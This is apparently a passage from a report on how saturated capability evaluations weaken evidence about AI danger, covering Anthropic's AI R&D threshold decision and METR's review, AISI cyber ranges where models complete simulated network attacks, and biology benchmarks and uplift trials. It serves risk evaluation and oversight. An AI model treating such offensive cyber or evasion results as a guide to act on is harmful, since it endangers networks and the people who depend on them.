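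These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. Real failures tend to bunch together, because a model that misunderstands a task gets many of its steps wrong. A model that makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten and fails half the steps on the tenth still averages 95% reliability per step, but it completes about 90% of the 32-step tasks instead of 19%. In this case the short test makes the model look much less dangerous than it is.

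Dependence can also work the other way. Later steps may be harder, or the model may lose track of what it did earlier. If reliability is 99% for the first 16 steps and 95% for the rest, the model succeeds only 37% of the time, but from a test of only the opening steps you would predict 72.5%.

The calculation also assumes that every error is fatal. If the model notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its chance of success becomes

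$$\left(p + (1 - p)r\right)^{32}$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five errors does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none. Recovering from mistakes may therefore matter as much as avoiding them, and a test made of isolated steps doesn't measure recovery. Some errors can't be repaired, however, such as when an intruder sets off an alarm and the defenders shut the network down.

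An attacker who can start over needs a less reliable model. With ten independent attempts, the 95% model completes the attack at least once 88% of the time. Small gains in reliability that the test misses therefore matter most when the attacker gets only one try.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research

Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses the threshold if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that models that can do AI research on their own could speed up AI progress until the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk stop working.

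The tests included one suite of machine-learning problems, another of research tasks based on past projects at Anthropic, and the 45 hardest usable problems from SWE-bench Verified. The last of these served a lower checkpoint, for software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Besides the kernel task described earlier, Anthropic reported these results:

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
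| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34-fold | 4-fold |
| Building a scaffold that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | 0.975 | 0.9 |
| Training a four-legged robot controller | 21.99 | 12 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |
| Writing a compiler, complex test cases | 65.8% | 90% |
| Research tasks based on past projects | 0.6124 | 0.6 |
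| Hardest SWE-bench Verified problems | 21.24 of 45 | More than 22.5 |

The model missed three of these marks, including the one for the compiler task, which was among the longest at an estimated forty hours of expert work. The three marks it passed most easily represented about four to eight hours. This fits the idea that a model can master short tasks before it can complete long ones, although Opus 4.6 passed a forty-hour mark on the kernel task with its experimental scaffold. The narrow miss on SWE-bench may be partly due to the benchmark's faulty problems.

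The score of 0.6124 shows that a test can stop ruling out a danger before models reach its maximum score. Anthropic had reasoned that a model unable to do most of these research tasks couldn't meet expectations for an entry-level researcher. It set the mark at 0.6 so that it could confidently rule out any model below it, and said higher scores would need closer scrutiny. The suite may still be useful for comparing models, since it could presumably register scores above 0.6124, but it could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below the capability threshold.

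Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling a danger out, and that the model had roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance. Its cybersecurity tests were saturated too, and it could not rule out biological dangers as clearly as it wanted. For AI research it relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 technical staff.

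In the survey, Anthropic asked whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It chose people from general research and maintenance roles as well as heavy users, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. At first, eleven people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible.

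Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Several had also said things that were hard to reconcile with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either meant an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as none out of 16.

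The comments were more informative than the count. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, struggled to revise its plans in light of new information, and lacked the judgement to find simple solutions. Several still thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. With some help from a person, it sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day. That person may have been fixing errors the model couldn't recover from alone, in which case a better scaffold could remove much of the gap.

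Anthropic also looked at real research tasks from its own work and found a significant number that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This was probably the best kind of evidence it had, because a model that can't do simple parts of a job can't take over the whole job. Such failures can therefore rule out that danger, as low test scores used to. But the system card describes them only briefly, so outsiders can't judge how common they were or whether a better scaffold would have prevented them.

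Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but called its position "a gray zone" and said that models in the near future would very probably cross it. The decision mattered less than usual because Opus 4.6 already had the level of security that crossing would have required. Crossing would also have required a written case explaining how Anthropic was containing the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic chose to write a report of that kind anyway. When a saturated test can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it is sensible to prepare for that possibility without claiming that the model has crossed.

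### METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, used the same evidence for a broader conclusion. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research, in AI or any other field, as very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet perform at the level of an entry-level researcher, so it was far from automating all of Anthropic's AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field Anthropic understood best.

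METR reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material, including the survey questions. The most damaging objection to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the answer scale. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Ruling out the danger requires a figure much closer to the 1.4% in the worked example. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

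METR also doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most that better elicitation could achieve with a model people had barely used. The survey depended on such guesses, because staff had to estimate what the model could do after three months of improvements that nobody had yet made.

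Other problems were smaller, but most made a reassuring result more likely. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out. A heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model, so nobody asked the other eleven whether they had underestimated the model. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups, found no sign of strong pressure, and considered this a minor issue.

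It also treated the sample size as a minor issue. Even if the 16 people had been a random sample of technical staff, none of them believing that the model met the threshold would be statistically compatible with about 17% of all technical staff believing that it did.

The result also wasn't quite zero, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but also prepared an updated version without the complaint because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

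A perfect survey would still have left gaps in the argument. An AI that can't automate all research might speed it up enormously. In METR's example, AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the direction. In terms of the four premises, Anthropic had tested for a skill that the danger may not require.

METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would become automated before dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this was likely, but said Anthropic should support the claim with evidence, such as comparisons between models and experts in each field.

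METR concluded that the published evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably disagree with the "very low" rating. It agreed with the rating because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

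This is a reasonable position, but it relies partly on evidence that a developer doesn't have when deciding whether to release a model. METR could point to months of public use because it finished its review in late April, and Anthropic had released the model in early February. The lack of reports is also stronger evidence about the public than about AI companies or governments. A member of the public who had automated a field of research would probably have talked about it, but a company or government might have kept quiet.

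Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, and METR says it wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and the published review was critical, so the veto right probably did little harm here.

### When continuity with earlier models can help

Defenders of the rule-out can reply that nobody meets a new model in complete ignorance. If its predecessor was well below the threshold, and the new model is only slightly better, then the new model is probably below it too. The argument replaces the missing low score with an estimate of distance:

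$$\theta_{\text{old}} + \Delta < T$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the predecessor's ability, $\Delta$ is the improvement, and $T$ is the ability at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose the old model is at 6, the threshold is at 10, and a new release normally adds about 1 point. The improvement would have to be about four times its usual size to reach the threshold. A developer could reasonably consider that unlikely even without a useful test of the new model.

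Anthropic had some evidence of this sort for Opus 4.6. None of the staff surveyed thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Anthropic also plotted its models' progress over time and estimated that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year, though it had "low confidence" in this estimate.

Anthropic had relied on continuity between models before. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a specified scope. Specifying a scope is a good idea because the developer has to say in advance how different a model can be before the old assessment stops applying.

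The reply is strongest when people have seen the old model fail at things that matter, and when an unsaturated test can measure the improvement. With a saturated test, the reasoning becomes circular. A one-point rise at the top of the scale could come from a small improvement or a very large one, so it can't show that the improvement was small.

Opus 4.5 was a poor starting point for the same reason. It had already scored 0.604 on the research tasks, just above the mark, and Anthropic had said at the time that it was becoming harder to rule a danger out with confidence. Anthropic would have had to go further back to find a model whose scores on this suite clearly put it below the threshold, and then allow for more than one step of improvement.

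Steps add up even when none looks unusual. In the example above, the fourth release reaches the threshold. If the developer's estimate of each step has an independent error of half a point, the total error after four releases is one point. If the developer makes the same mistake every time, it is two points. Anthropic declined to base a strong rule-out on one of its biology tests because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual change can hide the moment when a model crosses a threshold.

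Continuity also fails when developers change how they build or run models. The AI judges described in the previous section badly underestimated the first reasoning models because the judges had learned from an older kind of model. A new scaffold can cause a jump without a new model, as it did for Opus 4.6 on the kernel task. Smooth improvement in one skill can also suddenly change what a model can complete. In the example, raising reliability per step from 95% to 99% takes a 32-step attack from usually failing to usually succeeding.

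A rule-out extends much more safely to weaker models than to stronger ones. METR's agreement covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR said explicitly that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next assessment, reports that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. The February assessment had said "very low". According to Webull, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace. In the February survey, the median respondent had estimated a 100% gain in productivity from Opus 4.6 alone. A researcher can be twice as productive without the whole company moving twice as fast, since experiments still take time to run, but the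 difference is another reason not to rule out a danger based on what staff say about their own work.

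## Capability growth hidden by saturated cybersecurity tests

In early 2026, models reached the ceiling of Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity test. Evaluators were already running harder tests on some of the same models, and the results show how much improvement Cybench would not have detected.

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. The model gets a terminal and passes a challenge by submitting the hidden text. CyberGym contains about 1,500 flaws that people have already found and fixed in open-source software. The model gets a description of a flaw and the unfixed code, and passes if it triggers the flaw.

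Cybench scores had levelled off once before, when they were still low. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that scores stayed fairly flat through late 2024, with most models below 25%, and then climbed to 82% by November 2025. The test had plenty of headroom in 2024, so the first plateau was probably a real lull in progress, but the rise over the following year showed that it was not a lasting limit.

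In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench within 30 attempts and 66% of CyberGym on a single attempt. Anthropic described its cybersecurity tests as saturated and said it could no longer use them to track progress. That description fits Cybench better than CyberGym, where the model failed about a third of the tasks and so has room to improve unless most of the tasks it failed are faulty.

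Cybench looked saturated partly because Opus 4.6 had 30 attempts at each challenge. If attempts are independent, a model with only a 15% chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt will solve about 99% of them within 30. The score of about 100% doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 usually succeeded on the first attempt or needed most of the 30.

Allowing repeated attempts hides less of a capability gain when the weaker model keeps failing the same tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four, so it must have had almost no chance on some tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2%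 within four. The gap between the two models was similar on both measures, but Astra left 12 points of room for improvement on the first attempt and less than one within four, so a better successor could show much improvement only in the first-attempt score.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated computer networks called *cyber ranges* to measure how well models carry out longer attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI counts the steps completed, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

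AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, about half of the attack on the cyber range. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of Cybench, so that test, scored the same way, could not have shown Mythos Preview's improvement.

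AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

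The average for the first Mythos checkpoint comes from an uneven set of runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much further than Opus 4.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the three complete runs. There may be a few difficult steps where most runs stop, and a model that gets past them can often finish.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from 26% to 88%. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur more than a third of the time. The doubling on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

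Unequal token budgets complicate comparisons with older models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so comparing them is fair in that respect. For several earlier models, AISI ran 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. It capped all attempts by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation spent, with no plateau in the budgets tested. For the average number of steps $s$ and the number of tokens $T$, this means

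$$s = a + b \log_{10} T$$

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about $b$ steps. Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its score is a lower bound on what an attacker using more tokens could get from it.

Cybench challenges are separate puzzles, so the improvement on the range may reflect better planning and persistence rather than more skill at breaking into any one machine. The distinction matters less for estimating the threat than for understanding the model scientifically, because a real attacker needs both kinds of skill.

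AISI's early ranges were easier targets than the networks of well-run companies. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### How fast the length of cyber tasks doubles

AISI also estimates trends from a suite of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. It measures each task by how long a human expert needs, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

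$$h(t) = h_0 \, 2^{t/D}$$

Here $h_0$ is the horizon at the start, $t$ is the time since then, and $D$ is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI put $D$ at eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

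The suite had few hard tasks left by then. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI keeps the token limit even though it suppresses capability, because without it models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. This is a reasonable way to keep an old test usable for comparisons, but the trend then describes capability only under that limit. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so the trend probably understates how quickly capability is growing for an attacker who can afford them.

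The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This doesn't rule out problems with the tasks themselves. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The larger problem for the strongest models is that the suite has no tasks long enough to show where they begin to fail, so AISI could tell that they had beaten the trend but couldn't reliably measure by how much.

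CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 continued to exceed AISI's forecasts, even though the institute kept revising them upwards.

### A new range solved on first use

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive research and has stronger security controls, including automated protection on its computers. AISI chose not to plant a route through it, so the model had to find one.

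AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at its High level for cybersecurity, failed every time. AISI wrote that the range "was solved the first time we used it," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

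Zero Energy is already at its ceiling for these models. It clearly separates Sol from the two Astra models, but a jump from 0% to 100% doesn't show how large the improvement was. Success rates can't rank the two Astra models either, because twelve successes in twelve attempts show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 78%.

Successful runs still differ between models in cost and time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Prices and computer speeds can affect both figures, but a 60% fall in cost is useful to an attacker whatever the reason.

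The result also has limits as evidence about real networks:

- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. They therefore skipped part of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports.
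- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well with the simulation. The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks without human help. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and expected better scaffolds,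 larger budgets or human guidance to improve them.

The Last Ones may also have little room left for higher scores. If the newer Mythos checkpoint's four unfinished runs got about as far as the earlier checkpoint's did, it averaged about 26 of 32 steps. The logarithmic relationship between tokens and steps must also break down as scores approach 32, so evaluators won't be able to treat a flattening curve there as evidence that extra computation has stopped helping.

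### Tests built to replace the saturated ones

By mid-2026 the top scores on cybersecurity tests varied widely. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed 100% on InterCode-CTF, 93.3% on OpenAI's own cyber ranges and 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, each from a different model. David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it has an interest in the claim. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI were among the groups developing new tests.

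New tests can also saturate quickly. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Within a couple of months, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it.

OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On these flaws, Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens.

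Irregular provides the cleanest comparison, because it ran Sol and Astra on three of its own suites. Its Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks. CyScenarioBench consists of longer operations in which the model has to plan and recover from setbacks. FrontierCyber, which Irregular released in June 2026, sets goals on real phones, databases and other systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

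| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra leads Sol by 6 points on the short network tasks and by 32 on CyScenarioBench. A test ceiling could explain the smaller lead on the network tasks even if Astra had improved equally at both. Astra's odds of success on CyScenarioBench were about 3.9 times Sol's. The same improvement in odds on the network tasks would have raised Sol's score of 94% to only about 98%. This is a rough check because it treats all the tasks in a suite as equally difficult.

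Evasion, or avoiding detection, is the exception. Both models scored near 50%, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement, yet Astra hardly beat Sol. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once and never failed in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must involve evasion. If those two are faulty, there is less room for improvement than it seems. Otherwise, the flat score is some evidence that Astra's large gains in hacking did not extend to staying hidden. This matters for interpreting Zero Energy, where no human defender was looking for the model.

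CyScenarioBench may also saturate soon. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It would already score 90% if the test, like Cybench, counted a scenario as solved when any attempt succeeded.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test that leaves more room to measure improvement. The test has no planted flaws and no prescribed route. The model gets a fixed starting position and a goal, and automatic checks confirm whether it has reached the goal. Evaluators also credit partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without managing to use it, which reduces the floor effect on the harder challenges. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. In the process, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which it could not have remembered from published reports.

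The realism makes the scores harder to interpret. Test designers who plant a flaw know that a solution exists, but nobody can be sure of that for a FrontierCyber challenge that no model has solved, so its test ceiling is unknown. The zeros on the Elite challenges could mean that neither model is good enough, or that some of those systems have no flaw that would let a model achieve the goal.

Irregular also has to predict how difficult each challenge will be, and the predictions don't look very accurate. Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, when it should have fallen, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The total number of challenges solved is therefore more reliable than any claim that a model has reached a particular difficulty level.

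The challenges also change over time. A software update can remove the flaw a model would have used, and a published report can turn a difficult discovery into a routine one. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test, run at the same time. A higher score next year won't show that models have improved unless Irregular also reruns the older models.

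## What saturated biology tests show about real-world threat

A saturated test can also lead people to overestimate a threat. AI models now outscore specialists on several written biology tests. These tests are proxies for helping an amateur make a weapon, and a model that has mastered them may be much less help with the real task.

Harder questions can fix a biology test that is too easy, but not one that measures the wrong thing. If learner drivers get full marks on a written theory test, harder questions about road signs would show which of them knows the most about road signs, but an examiner would still have to watch them drive to find out who can park. Similarly, if a biology test leaves out a skill that an attack depends on, evaluators need a different kind of test. Some tests have this problem even though models still score well below full marks on them.

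### What the written tests measure

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. Sets of questions that software can grade made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public benchmarks were the most common: WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. SecureBio also wrote the set of "creative biology" questions that Anthropic uses.

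| Test | What it measures | State |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Textbook-style knowledge that could be hazardous | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills, such as reading figures and finding errors in protocols | Largely saturated by June 2025 |
| VCT | Troubleshooting of virology experiments, including know-how that researchers seldom write down | Best score 43.8% in June 2025; Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in February 2026 |
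| Creative biology | Unusual knowledge useful for engineering harmless organisms | Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% in February 2026 |

In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors that the designers added to published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The exercise also no longer separates the best models. A harder version would separate them again, but it would add little to what we know about the weapons threat.

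VCT is more relevant, and models still have room to improve on it. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg think Anthropic was probably mistaken to call the test saturated when its Claude 4 models beat that figure. A model that scores twice as high as the experts, about 44%, still gets most of the questions wrong. That score would be near the test's ceiling only if about half the questions were faulty, which Ho and Berg consider implausible given how carefully SecureBio reviewed them. But they say the ceiling could still be well below 100%, because the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

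Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". Sceptics say the written tests miss the main obstacles to making a weapon. One is the hands-on skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. Another is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think they may be overstated. Virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

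They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this step "precautionary and provisional" because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

### How much uplift a trial can register

An *uplift trial* tests whether a model helps people by comparing a group that does a task with AI to a control group that does it without. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift trials on biological tasks as the strongest evidence of AI-enabled risk, above written tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions.

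Uplift trials have ceilings too. If researchers express uplift as the assisted group's score divided by the control group's score, the largest uplift they can observe is

$$U_{\max} = \frac{c}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

where $c$ is the test ceiling and $s_{\text{control}}$ is the control group's score. The better people do without AI, the less improvement the trial can show.

Anthropic may have set a threshold that no model could reach when it tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, which Ho and Berg noticed would require a score of 125%. If scores were capped at 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and a model that led every participant to a perfect plan would have passed as safe. The model card didn't give the range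 of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold could be reached.

The control group may also do so well that AI hardly matters, so a small uplift can mean either that the model is unhelpful or that the task was already easy. In a discussion of the second case under *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, one reply is that it "seems bad", but that safeguards on AI models are probably not the way to reduce the risk.

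### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI, which included the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

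The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The available models included OpenAI's o3, which had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on VCT. Access to a model with expert-level answers did not turn most novices into competent experimenters within eight weeks.

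AI may still have made a difference. Almost everyone in both groups failed, so the main measure had a floor effect. A participant who got stuck on the first step and one who nearly finished both counted as failures. The number of participants who succeeded differed by only one between the groups, and the uncertainty interval for the ratio of their success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% completion rate they observed in the control group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12.3%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17.4%, the chance of detecting it was only 73%.

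The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access raises the success rate on a typical task of this sort about 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35). That interval includes the 2.15-fold increase implied by the success rates they had planned for, so although the trial makes a large effect less likely, it doesn't rule out the relative improvement they had expected.

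The cell-growing task had the most room for a difference in either direction. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Because more than half the control group succeeded, AI could have raised the success rate at most about 1.8-fold.

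Counting intermediate steps shows how far people got even when they failed, as it does in a simulated cyberattack. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets past an early obstacle has a chance at all the later steps, so a modest advantage at the start can show up many times. When the researchers modelled how far people progressed on each task, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

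The trial also suggests some reasons why high benchmark scores translated so poorly into laboratory results. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific DNA sequences and materials. Novices often can't spot such errors, though a specialist might. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Participants may also not have known how to use the models well, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. However, heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

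To measure the most a model can contribute, evaluators would have to train its users as well as improve its prompts and tools. Participants in this trial received four hours of training, which may not have been enough. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

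The laboratory setting could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they tested the steps separately. But a real attacker might be more motivated and could try for longer than eight weeks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the expert trial

More capable models don't always help experts more. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model largely saturated the automated tests for the higher of the company's two biological thresholds, which concerned substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The model did better than Opus 4.5 on some tests but not on others.

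| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 52.4% | 60.3% |
| VCT | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| Long virology task, first version | 84.5% | 79% |
| Long virology task, second version | 91.2% | 90% |
| Protocols written by experts with the model's help | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Critical failures in those protocols, out of 18 (lower is better) | 5.6 | 6.6 |

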